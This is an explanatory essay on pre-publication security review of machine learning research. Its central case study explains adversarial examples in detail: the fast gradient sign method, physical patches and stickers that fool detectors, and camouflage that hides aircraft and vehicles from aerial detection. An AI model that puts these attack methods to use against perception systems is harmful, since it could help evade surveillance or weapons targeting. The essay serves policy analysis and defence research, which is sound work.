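# Reviewing AI research for military and security risks before publication

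## What is a security review of AI papers, and why has it been proposed?

A security review of a research paper, or publication-stage review, takes place after researchers finish their work and before they release it. The reviewer asks whether release would create a security risk, for instance by giving a criminal group or a hostile army a method it lacked, and whether some other form of release would lower that risk. For example, researchers could publish the paper but keep back the code, wait some months, or share the most sensitive part only with people they have vetted. Biotechnology and computer security already have such checks. Machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn patterns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, mostly has none. Since 2018, some researchers and policy analysts have asked whether it should.

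### From an idea to a public model

A university group might want to train a model to recognise the same person in footage from different cameras. A hospital could use the model to find a confused patient who has wandered off, but a secret police force could also use it to follow a dissident across a city.

The people who can stop the project at the outset are the researchers, their supervisor and whoever funds the work. A university ethics board may also have a say, but *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) points out that ethical review tends to look at a study's effects on individual subjects and much less at its effects on society. The paper also reports a survey of people who work on natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with human language. Those who could say when they thought about misuse mostly named the choice of project and the writing of the paper,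 and less often the time after submission. The largest group (31.8%) took no steps to prevent misuse of their work. Only 48 people completed the survey, so these figures are rough.

Once the group has written its paper, it can post a preprint, a public version that has not gone through peer review. Machine learning researchers usually post preprints on arXiv, a free online archive. arXiv's operators do basic checks of whether a submission is eligible, but these are not a security review. Once posted, the paper stays public even if the group withdraws it, because arXiv adds a notice and keeps the original.

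Often a conference decides only then whether to accept a paper. In computer science, conferences rank as high as journals or higher. According to *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) grew from 489 in 2017 to 11,663 in 2025. Reviewers score each paper, and the organisers accept or reject it. ICLR accepts only 26% to 33% of submissions.

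Conferences can reject a paper, but by then it is often already public. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) looked for the 5,361 submissions to the 2021 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and found 1,934 of them on arXiv before the review process ended. Authors had posted 1,016 of those more than a month before the submission deadline. At ICML 2023, according to *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025), authors had posted over a quarter of submissions before the deadline and over half before they saw their reviews. The two studies may not have calculated these shares from the same set of papers, so the apparent rise is uncertain. Some venues restrict early posting, but they do so to keep authors anonymous, not to prevent misuse of the methods. When Rastogi and colleagues wrote, the main conferences on computational linguistics barred authors from posting between a month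 before the deadline and the end of review, and a few engineering venues barred preprints until acceptance.

Rejecting a paper denies its authors a publication but does little to stop the method from spreading. The ICLR figures are consistent with this. Of all submissions from 2017 to 2025, 77% matched an entry in Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research, which is more than twice the share that the conference accepted.

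Authors may release the code, data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) with the preprint, months later, or never. The group, its employer and any company that hosts the files each have another chance to block release at this stage. Blocking it here may well matter most, because anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model without repeating the training, and nobody can recall a copy once it has been downloaded. The incentives favour release. In the data behind *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025), about 44% of papers that came with code or data were accepted, against 33% of those that came without. Stronger groups may be more likely to share, so the gap does not prove that sharing helps a paper get accepted, but an ambitious student will probably conclude that it does.

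A timely review of this project therefore has to take place before the preprint, inside the group or its institution. Otherwise, it can cover only the code and the weights.

### The terms of the debate

Dual-use research is research done for a beneficial or neutral purpose that others, including armed forces, can also use to cause harm. The camera project is an example. Definitions vary. The European Union's covers goods, software and technology with both civilian and military applications, so a tracking program that an army buys openly would qualify. Kaffee and colleagues define dual use as the malicious reuse of work that was developed without harmful intent. Under their definition, the same purchase qualifies only if the army's use is malicious, and the parties are likely to disagree about whether it is.

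Research artefacts are the things a project can release: the idea, the paper, the code, the data and the trained model. A group can decide separately whether to release each one. For example, it might publish its paper on camera tracking but withhold the footage it filmed in a hospital.

The proposals for review also draw on several ways to delay or restrict the release of work. Coordinated disclosure is the computer security practice of telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public. For example, a researcher might warn a software company and publish after the flaw is fixed. Staged release means publishing the artefacts in steps, with time between them to watch for misuse. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that writes text. Managed access means giving the sensitive artefacts only to people who have been vetted for a stated purpose. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*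 (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of AI research on attacking software, which trusted organisations could share among themselves to find weaknesses.

A security review is easy to confuse with scientific peer review, especially if the same conference runs both. Peer reviewers judge whether the work is correct, new and worth reading, while security reviewers consider what a hostile reader could do with it. These aims can conflict, because explaining a method so clearly that any competent student can repeat it is good science but makes the security problem worse if the method is dangerous.

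Government testing of AI models is something else again. There, officials or their contractors examine a finished model, usually one that a company has built to sell, and try out what it can do, for instance whether it will help a user break into a computer network. They may never see a paper. Conversely, many papers that would worry a security reviewer describe a technique and come with no model to test. (Whether a government can require such tests, or stop a paper, is a legal question for a later section.)

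### How civilian research reaches armed forces

The simplest way for AI research to reach armies is for them or their suppliers to read conference papers, as anyone can. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023) traced three decades of papers in computer vision, the part of AI that interprets images, into later patents. It linked the research to more than 11,000 surveillance patents and found that the number of papers linked to such patents rose more than fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. Kalluri, Agnew, Cheng and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version in *Nature* in 2025. According to a summary from Nature Asia, it covered more than 19,000 papers and 23,000 patents, and in a random sample 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents involved extracting data about humans. However, a patent does not prove that anyone deployed the invention, and police forces or companies, rather than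 armies, carry out a good deal of surveillance.

When a paper's code and weights are public, readers don't have to rebuild the method themselves. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) describe AI companies that work with armed forces to adapt commercial models by training them further on military data. They are concerned about the use of these models for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance. If a model's weights are public, armed forces can adapt it in the same way without the company's help or knowledge.

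Military contractors can also train their own systems on shared datasets of images that academics collected and labelled. Some research reaches the military through staff and contracts, without being published. Google, for example, worked on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to detect objects automatically in drone footage, and internal emails leaked in 2018 showed deliberate efforts to hide its involvement. *The Weaponization of Computer Vision* (Garcia and Katirai, 2026) recounts this episode and examines 469 companies and research institutes that sponsored the three main computer vision conferences between 2004 and 2024. It found documented ties to military work for 136 of them and to surveillance for another 70, or 44% in total. About 30% of the sponsors with such ties did not advertise them.

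One of their cases is a 2020 workshop on fair face recognition at the European Conference on Computer Vision, which included a competition to verify faces accurately while reducing bias by gender and skin colour. The 151 participants submitted more than 1,800 entries. AnyVision, an Israeli face recognition company, funded the prizes (€1,000 for first place, €500 each for second and third) and labelled the images in the dataset. Its main clients included Israeli authorities, and its systems were in use across the occupied Palestinian territory. Face recognition is less accurate on people who are not white, so research that removes this bias would also make a system like AnyVision's work better on the people it is used to monitor.

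A surveillance supplier paid for and helped build a research resource that its organisers presented as a social good. Garcia and Katirai do not trace any entry from the competition into a product, and they say their data show correlation, not causation. The Israeli military used the best-known targeting systems, Gospel and Lavender, in Gaza. Khlaaf and colleagues cite them as a precedent for what general-purpose commercial models might do in war, but note that neither system is such a model.

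A publication-stage review could reach the methods, code, weights and datasets in these examples. It could not reach a contract or a new hire.

### The proposal since 2018

Two groups started the debate in 2018 with different aims. One was Brundage and colleagues, 26 authors from universities, think tanks and companies, who published their report that February, a year after a workshop at Oxford. They observed that machine learning researchers shared nearly everything by default, and asked whether some results, such as work on digital security or on how to fool models, should first go through a risk assessment to decide how openly to share them. They added that such assessments might be premature while few critical systems relied on AI. They also warned against using concern about misuse as an excuse for secrecy that is really commercially motivated.

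The other group came from the Future of Computing Academy, part of the main professional society for computer scientists. In *It's Time to Do Something*, first circulated in 2018, Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021) asked peer reviewers to insist that papers discuss their likely negative effects as well as their benefits. They did not want reviewers to reject papers over those effects, even when authors and reviewers agree that a paper will do more harm than good. They wanted the pressure to fall on grant applications and on the careers of researchers who keep choosing harmful projects.

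The disagreement became public that August in Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* (2018). Brent Hecht defended publication accompanied by discussion. Jack Clark of OpenAI and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, had both contributed to the February report, and they held that in rare cases a paper should not be published. Scharre said one reason to suppress a harmful finding is that it is difficult to discover but easy to reproduce. Clark accepted that selective openness would set research back but thought it was worthwhile. Researchers interviewed for Axios' *Confronting demons of the computer age* (2018) pointed to advances in AI and the 2016 American election to explain why the argument broke out when it did.

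Both ideas were soon tried. OpenAI at first held back the full version of GPT-2, and Sam Bowman of New York University objected, in Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, that the move slowed researchers without any real long-term effect on safety. In 2020 NeurIPS, another leading conference, began to require a statement of broader impact, which is close to what Hecht and colleagues had wanted. *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) called for more evidence on both sides: threat modelling with experts from outside AI, closer study of the harm from reduced openness, and experiments by conferences and laboratories, which would share what they learned. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups, then published a white paper urging research leaders to examine possible consequences earlier in a project. Kaffee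 and colleagues drew up a checklist on dual use for conferences to add to their existing ethics forms.

Much of the 2018 report concerns criminals, terrorists and authoritarian governments, but by 2026 the worry had shifted somewhat towards ordinary business between technology companies and armies or police forces. Garcia and Katirai write about this business and argue that making researchers aware of it is not enough, partly because the European Union's AI Act exempts military applications. A reviewer looking for misuse might not think to ask about a lawful sale to a ministry of defence.

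### The case in three premises

With the history stripped away, the argument for publication-stage review rests on three claims:

1. Some machine learning papers raise the risk of serious harm, because they let someone do a thing that he could not otherwise have done, or not so soon.
2. Reviewers can recognise those papers before release, without flagging so many harmless ones that the process becomes unworkable.
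3. Changing how authors release those papers, by delay, by omission or by restricted access, reduces the harm.

The argument for review depends on three claims: some papers raise risk, reviewers can identify them, and changing how they are released reduces the harm. If reviewers can't identify dangerous papers, review only adds paperwork. If they can but the methods spread anyway, review takes up authors' time without making anyone safer. Scharre's test applies to the first claim. If a finding is hard to discover, an attacker probably doesn't have it already, and if it is easy to reproduce, reading the paper is enough. Bowman denied the third claim when objecting to OpenAI. Even someone who accepts all three must still weigh the benefit of review against the harm to open science.

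Evidence can count against these claims about papers and how reviewers and attackers behave. The test case is adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has slightly altered to make a model get them wrong.

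## What are adversarial examples, and why do they matter to armed forces?

Most research on adversarial examples concerns images. A person sees nothing wrong with an altered image, but the model gives it an absurd label, often with high confidence.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They studied neural networks, models that pass an input through many layers of simple arithmetic and that now do most image recognition. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a barely visible change that made the network give a wrong label. One network labelled a whole set of altered photographs "ostrich". The researchers had expected a good network to ignore such small changes, because they don't alter what a photograph shows.

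Random changes have a much weaker effect. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to pictures of handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and the classifier still got about half of them right. It got none of the adversarial versions right, although those changes were only about a sixteenth as large. The attacker therefore has to choose the change, which is a mathematical problem that a computer can solve.

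### How an attacker finds the change

The image is a list of numbers $x$, each between 0 and 1, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. The correct label is $y$, and the model's weights are $\theta$. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss $J(\theta, x, y)$, which is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The attacker leaves the weights fixed and looks for a change $\delta$ to the image that raises the loss as much as possible.

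$$\max_{\delta}\; J(\theta, x+\delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\text{ and every value of } x+\delta \text{ lying between 0 and 1}$$

The symbol $\|\delta\|_\infty$ stands for the largest change to any single number in the list, and $\varepsilon$ is the limit the attacker sets on that change so that nobody notices it. Szegedy and colleagues had instead fixed a wrong label and looked for the smallest change that would produce it, which required a slow search for each image.

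Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x'$ is the altered image. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ has one entry for each number in the image, showing how fast the cost $J$ rises as that number rises. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, +1 or −1. Multiplying by $\varepsilon$ then moves every number by the full allowance in the direction that raises the cost. Developers already compute gradients in nearly the same way when they train a network, so the attack takes little computation. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.007, a change about as small as an ordinary image file can record, a leading classifier of the time labelled a panda as a gibbon.

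*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that the method was designed to be fast, not to find the smallest change that works. Taking several smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each gives better results.

It may seem odd that a change nobody can see has such a large effect. Goodfellow and colleagues explain it by simple addition. Suppose that a model multiplies each number in the image by a weight, adds up the results, and labels the image "truck" if the total is above zero. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Suppose also that the average absolute weight is 0.01. The attacker raises each number that has a positive weight by 1/255 and lowers each number that has a negative weight by the same amount. That is one step on the 255-step scale of an ordinary image file, so no pixel visibly changes. But every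 one of these changes pushes the total in the same direction:

$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 5.9$$

If the model uses the standard logistic function to turn scores into probabilities, a shift of 5.9 raises the model's estimated probability that an image with a score of −3 shows a truck from 5% to 95%. If the attacker had chosen the direction of each change by tossing a coin, most of the changes would have cancelled out. With every weight exactly 0.01 in size, the score would typically have moved by about 0.015.

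A neural network is not a simple sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that engineers design networks to behave almost like one because such networks are easier to train. Their experiments support this. On handwritten digits, they used a much looser bound of 0.25, which still left the digits readable. The single step made one network misread 89.4% of images, and its average confidence in its answers was 97.6%.

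### What the attacker has to know

The formula requires the gradient, which can't be computed without the model's weights. An attacker who has the weights can carry out a "white-box" attack, meaning one made with full knowledge of the model. Such attacks are plausible because many developers start from models whose weights anyone can download.

In a query-only or "black-box" attack, the attacker can submit images to a model and see its outputs but can't inspect the model itself. The attacker can make many small changes to an image and use the outputs to work out which changes cause errors. Alternatively, the attacker can collect a large number of outputs, train a substitute model on them, develop an attack using full knowledge of the substitute, and then try it on the real target. An army that wants to hide from an enemy's drone probably can't use either method, because the enemy won't let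 it submit images. It has to guess what kind of model the enemy uses and hope that an attack developed on a similar model also works on the enemy's.

Such attacks often carry over from one model to another, but not reliably. Szegedy and colleagues altered images of digits to fool one model, then tested them on others. Between two simple linear models, the altered digits caused errors up to 87% of the time. Between two small neural networks of slightly different sizes, the rate was 6.6% in one direction and 20.3% in the other. Even these lower rates are far above chance, since somewhat stronger random noise caused no errors in either network.

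Goodfellow and colleagues think an altered input that fools one model tends to fool others because models trained for the same task end up with similar weights, and an attacker only needs to change the input in roughly the right direction. When their network and a much simpler model both misread the same altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

### Attacks on real objects

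All of this assumes that the attacker can edit the image file. Someone who wants to fool a camera has to change the scene in front of it instead, and the angle, distance, lighting or limits of the printer can ruin the effect.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by simulating those conditions. Instead of optimising the attack for one picture, they optimised its average effect over many random views:

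$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y^{*}\mid t(x'))\big]$$

In this formula, $y^{*}$ is the label the attacker wants, $t$ is one random combination of viewpoint, lighting and printing error from a range $T$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all such combinations. A further term, omitted here, penalises visible changes. The researchers used the method to design the surface of a turtle, 3D-printed it, and photographed it from 100 different viewpoints. A standard classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16, and labelled it a turtle in 2. A baseball designed to be classified as an espresso was labelled an espresso in 59 photographs and a baseball in 10. The classifier made no errors on unaltered prints of either object.

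The turtle fooled the one classifier it was designed to fool, and Athalye and colleagues had full knowledge of that classifier's weights. They also manufactured the whole object, which is easier than altering an existing one. They found that an attack generally needs a more visible change if it has to work from a wider range of views.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, trained a classifier on American road signs and used its weights to decide where to put a few black and white stickers, made to look like graffiti, on a real stop sign. They photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away, and the classifier labeled it a 45 mph speed limit sign every time. When they filmed it from a moving car, the classifier made the same error in 84.8% of the frames they sampled. A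 second classifier, trained mainly on German signs, failed in 12 of the 15 positions and 87.5% of the frames.

The test conditions favoured the attack. The car drove along a straight track at no more than 20 mph, and the researchers did not control the light or compare weather conditions. They also cropped each image by hand around the sign. With a rougher automatic crop, the classifiers gave the chosen wrong label only 70% and 60% of the time on average. The researchers did not determine whether the stickers would work on a model whose weights the attacker didn't have.

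A self-driving car does not receive images already cropped to the sign, so it needs a detector, a model that finds the objects in a scene and then labels them. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) used data shared by Eykholt and colleagues and reported that such signs did not fool standard detectors at the time. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their method did fool a detector called YOLO.

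Later work attacked detectors directly, usually with an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that makes a model misread whatever it is on or near. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) designed one for a person to hold in front of the body. According to *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), a survey, the printed patch hid people from the detector YOLO. However, it was designed for YOLO's second version and works poorly against the third, as Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) note in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. Other researchers have since printed a pattern on a sweater that worked against both versions and a detector of a different design.

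### Hiding aircraft and vehicles from the air

Drones and satellites collect more images than analysts can look at, so armed forces can use software that picks out possible aircraft, vehicles or ships and passes only those images to a person. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020) explains that if the software misses an aircraft, the analyst never sees the image. A patch on the wing can therefore replace a net over the whole aircraft, even though a person glancing at the image would spot the aircraft at once.

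Two members of that team worked at the Dutch defence ministry, and others at TNO, a Dutch research organisation. They took satellite and aerial images of aircraft, added patches digitally, and measured the detector's average precision, a score that falls when the detector misses objects or raises false alarms. The larger of the two main patch designs covered only about 4% of the box a detector would draw around the aircraft. They also tried patches of random noise, to separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering part of the image.

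| Patch on top of the aircraft | Average precision with random noise | Average precision with adversarial pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Larger (about 4% of the box) | 52.3% | 5.6% |
| Smaller (about 1% of the box) | 94.0% | 37.8% |

A patch beside the aircraft was much less effective, lowering average precision only to 83.3%. A patch in duller colours, which a person would be less likely to notice, was also much less effective. The team tested only one detector and had full access to it. They didn't put a printed patch on a real aircraft, but thought one would probably work about as well.

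The experiment by Du and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that. They printed patches for three cars and filmed them from a tenth-floor balcony, 40 metres up, and from a drone at 60 metres. Some patches were sheets on the roof, a little over a metre long, and others were strips on the ground around the car. The strips worked better in digital tests, but the roof patches worked better in the field, where the results depended heavily on the conditions. The detection score for a white car in the shade, filmed from the balcony, fell to about 20% of its original value, while the score for a white car in the sun, filmed from the drone, fell only to about 75%.

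Du and colleagues conclude that the attack is a "realistic threat", including to satellite imagery. Their tests show that it can work from a low-flying drone, but not that it works from orbit, where the whole car might be a few pixels across. The researchers simulated rain, snow and fog on a computer. They also assumed that the attacker had the detector's weights, arguing that the target may have taken its detector from an open-source project. They put their code and data online, and a security reviewer would have to decide whether that was wise.

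A second field test would help, but there may not be one. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, report new digital results, in which a roof patch cut the detector's average precision from 56% to 6%. But their table of field results contains the same figures as the one Du and colleagues published five years earlier, so those results should not count as independent confirmation.

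Adversarial examples can disguise military objects as well as hide them. Adhikari and colleagues mention earlier work on patches that made a classifier label a warship as a civilian vessel. In principle, adversarial examples could also serve as decoys. Goodfellow and colleagues generated small images that look like noise to a person but that a classifier labels "airplane" with at least 50% confidence. About one attempt in four succeeded. Such a decoy could be a printed sheet instead of an inflatable aircraft, but it would have to still fool the classifier after printing, at a distance and in changing light, which Goodfellow and colleagues did not test.

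Mistakes in target recognition can be more serious still. A false detection wastes someone's time if software only sorts images for an analyst, but if a missile steers itself by comparing its sensor image with a stored picture, there may be nobody to notice the mistake. An adversary could use that to save an aircraft or, in the worst case, to draw fire onto something harmless.

### Tyres on Russian bombers

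The best-known battlefield example is crude. A satellite photograph from 28 August 2023 shows a Russian Tu-95 bomber at Engels air base with car tyres on its wings and fuselage. A year later Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, cited the practice as an example at a public roundtable. She said that if you put tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty" recognising the plane.

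The press reported her remark with varying certainty. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* took it as confirmation of the outlet's own theory. The Defense Post's *Russia Covering Warplanes With Tires to Confuse Ukraine Missiles* (2024) treated confusing missiles as the likely aim. Business Insider wrote only that tyres "can" confuse weapons, and added that some observers thought they were shields. Russia has never explained the tyres, according to SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?*.

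The photographs establish that the tyres were there, but the explanation rests on one American official and some informed guesswork. Her remark describes how the trick could work and doesn't report that any missile missed. The missiles may not use neural networks either. In an earlier article, *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires*, The War Zone suggested that the tyres break up an aircraft's infrared signature and so defeat an older technique, in which a missile compares the scene below with a stored image. In *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack*, the outlet also calls it "very likely" that Russia repainted warships in the Black Sea to confuse the British-French Storm Shadow missile, but its case depends largely on timing.

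Tyres on a wing are not strictly an adversarial example, because there is no sign that anyone calculated where to put them, but they help in judging what research papers add. Covering part of an aircraft with clutter is an old idea, and the Dutch results suggest that it works to some extent without any mathematics. The larger patch of random noise cut average precision to 52.3%, while the published method cut it to 5.6%. That difference is roughly what a military reader would gain from the paper, provided that the patch survives outdoors and the enemy uses a similar detector.

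### Attacks and defences in 2025 and 2026

Adversarial training, one of the main defences, is as old as the fast attack. Developers generate adversarial examples while they train a model and teach it the correct labels. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried this, their network's error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its average confidence when it was wrong was still high, at 81.4%.

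Researchers still rely on adversarial training. All four robust models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) had been trained this way, three of them for 300 passes through the training images. The paper drew on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks defences by how many images a model labels correctly under a standard set of attacks. Under its rules for large photographs, the attacker can change each pixel value by at most 4/255 of the full range.

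This bound works well for research on invisible changes but poorly for the military problem. Printed patches, stickers, paint and tyres alter only a small part of the picture, but they can alter that part as much as the designer wants. A model could therefore rank first on the leaderboard and still miss an aircraft with a bright square on its wing.

Other defences inspect or repair the image before the model uses it. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of risks to robots and vehicles, describes systems that look for abnormal inputs, restore damaged ones, or combine the camera with lidar, which measures distance by laser. Lidar should help especially against printed patterns, because a flat sheet of paper barely changes an aircraft's shape. Methods designed for patches search an image for areas with suspiciously busy detail and blur or cover them. When Adhikari and colleagues reviewed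 these patch methods in 2020, most protected classifiers and few protected detectors. They planned to flag suspicious images for a human operator, which requires some of the labour that automation was meant to save.

Many newer systems combine vision with language, so that a user can ask questions about a picture. They often share an image encoder, a component that turns the picture into numbers the rest of the system can use. The survey reports that adversarial training of the encoder alone can make every system built on it more robust. But sharing an encoder can also help attackers. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) repeats the finding that an example made for one model often fools others, and if two systems contain the same public encoder, an attacker already has a copy of part of the target system.

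Attackers have made progress as well. Woo and Lee cite recent work on camouflage that works from several viewpoints and on patches that disrupt object tracking in video. They also cite evidence that an attack may work with one camera and fail with another, because cameras process images differently. Researchers also study the inks, as in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026). Nobody has a general solution yet, as the title of *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) implies.

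The evidence from the field comes from detectors older than the models that matter now. Du and colleagues tested YOLOv3, and in 2026 Woo and Lee used the same detector while conceding that it was not the most recent. Armed forces do not publish which detectors they use or how well these resist attack. Even when outsiders can show that a patch defeats a public model under known conditions, they therefore have to guess whether it would defeat a military one.

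## Does publishing an attack help attackers or defenders more?

When researchers publish a way to fool a model, both attackers and defenders can read it. The offence-defence balance of a publication is whether it helps people who would do harm more than people who would prevent it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out what this balance depends on. It covers only security, so a paper that helps attackers more might still be worth publishing for what it adds to science.

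### What the balance depends on

A paper gives nothing to attackers who would soon have had the same knowledge anyway. Counterfactual availability (Shevlane and Dafoe write "counterfactual possession") is how soon attackers would have had the knowledge without the paper. They might work the method out themselves or learn it from one another. They might also read it in another group's paper a few months later, but Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave this possibility out, because if every group published on the grounds that another group would, nobody would ever hold anything back. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to make. That is a good question for someone writing rules for a field, but a single conference that wants to predict the effect of its own delay still has to consider other groups, because it can't stop them from publishing.

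Attackers also have to be able to use what they read, and some never look at research or wouldn't understand it. Some papers contain everything needed for an attack, while others help only readers who already have money, equipment and know-how. A paper about a defence can also help attackers, for instance by showing what triggers a detection system.

Publication matters most to people who are skilled enough to apply the work but not to have discovered it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone." Who falls into the zone depends on what the researchers release. A new idea mostly helps experts who had nearly reached it themselves. Code helps people who couldn't have written it from the paper, and model weights help people who can't afford to train the model.

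Publishing an attack also helps defenders little if they would have known about the problem anyway. Otherwise, the benefit depends on how many more people will work on a defence because of the paper, whether a good defence exists, and how easily it spreads. A company can protect every user of its website at once by changing the code, but someone has to replace a city's locks one by one.

### Why software flaws are a poor guide

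Both sides of the argument over GPT-2 borrowed from computer security. OpenAI described its staged release as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from that field. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first objected that such models weren't dangerous. He later accepted that they were, but argued that the danger was a reason for more openness, as in security research. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published their copy, and one pointed out that researchers often withhold details of a software flaw for only about a month.

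Shevlane and Dafoe think these comparisons mislead, because nearly every factor that favours publication is unusually strong for software flaws. The company responsible can often write a patch within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely and reaches users through automatic updates. Flaws are also plentiful and easier to find than scientific discoveries, so an attacker may well have found the same one already.

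Physical locks, by contrast, can be hard to fix after an attack is published. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from any ordinary key to that building. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. He acknowledged that there was no simple and complete remedy short of giving up master keys, which would mean changing locks by hand all over the world. Nuclear research is a more extreme case, because a centrifuge blueprint helps a country enrich uranium but doesn't help its neighbour build a better bunker.

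Shevlane and Dafoe expect much misuse of AI to be hard to patch because it exploits social habits. In one case, criminals faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone, exploiting people's reasonable trust in voices they know. Software that detects fake voices might have to monitor private calls, and it would sometimes flag real voices as fake. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication makes security worse in "a significant fraction of cases" in AI, but they don't estimate the fraction.

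Adversarial examples don't fit this argument neatly. A sticker on a stop sign exploits a weakness in software rather than a social habit. Of all AI research, work on adversarial examples seems the most likely to resemble the publication of software flaws.

### The case for openness

Security researchers distrust secrecy for reasons that predate computers. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) traces their view to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that it should cause no trouble if the enemy stole a military cipher system. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later told designers to assume that the enemy knows the system. The paper concedes that hiding a design makes an attack harder, but objects to relying on secrecy. A design's flaws exist whether or not anyone has described them, and decades of experience suggest that secrecy leads to weaker designs.

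Cryptography provides the best evidence. NIST, the American standards agency, holds public competitions in which entrants must fully describe their encryption methods and everyone else tries to break them. Many software companies now pay outsiders who report flaws, whereas in earlier decades companies often threatened them with legal action. But even security researchers don't usually publish everything at once. They mostly practise coordinated disclosure, and they expect a paper about an attack to offer a remedy or at least a lesson for designers.

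*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* also cites security expert Bruce Schneier's caveat that open code is safer only if people study it and its developers fix the flaws promptly. Machine learning largely meets the first condition. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) refers to thousands of papers on its security. However, of the 88 that appeared at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 72% focused on attacks and 28% on defences.

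The comparison with ciphers fails on the condition about fixing weaknesses promptly. A cipher's users can recover from a theft because they can keep the key secret and change it, but a model has no such key. The nearest equivalent is regular retraining, since a pattern designed for the old version may fail on the new one. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) gives quarterly retraining as an example. Retraining can make an attack expire sooner but doesn't remove the weakness.

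### A decade of failed defences

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) counts 18 proposed defences that three follow-up papers had shown to be weaker than their inventors reported. Many of these defences were in effect security by obscurity. They made the gradient useless to an attacker, but the model still made the same mistakes on altered images, and attackers only needed another way to find them.

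In this case, open publication helped in the way its supporters say it does. If researchers had kept their attacks to themselves, developers might have put some of those 18 defences into real products and trusted them. However, the competitions in cryptography also produced methods that survived, in addition to exposing bad ones.

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) says that work on defences has "stalled". It puts much of the blame on reviewers, who expect a defence to be almost perfect against an attacker with unlimited access to the model, yet accept papers on attacks that hardly anyone could carry out. Its example is a paper in which a nurse or doctor evades software that detects improper access to patient records, which would require the detection model itself and accurate knowledge of tens of thousands of requests by colleagues. *A Survey of Adversarial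 Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still describes attacks as a significant obstacle to practical use.

Adversarial training remains the simplest defence that measurably works, but it has a drawback. Eykholt and colleagues trained the same network with and without it, then measured what share of small everyday photographs each version labelled correctly.

| Training | No attack | Attacker has the weights | Attacker can only send queries |
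|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.07% | 2.25% | 42.67% |
| Adversarial | 82.60% | 51.59% | 81.32% |

Suppose a network receives 1,000 images, 10 of which are attacks by someone who has its weights. With ordinary training, the network mislabels about 69 of the 990 normal images and nearly all of the attacks. With adversarial training, it mislabels about 172 normal images and 5 attacks. Adversarial training therefore stops about five attacks but causes more than 100 extra mistakes on normal images, so it is worthwhile only if a successful attack does at least 21 times as much damage as a mistake on a normal image.

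Raff and colleagues reason similarly and advise most companies against using robust models, which they say can also take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation to train. But they make an exception for governments, whose adversaries are states with enormous resources. For an air force, missing a bomber could easily be worse than 21 false alarms.

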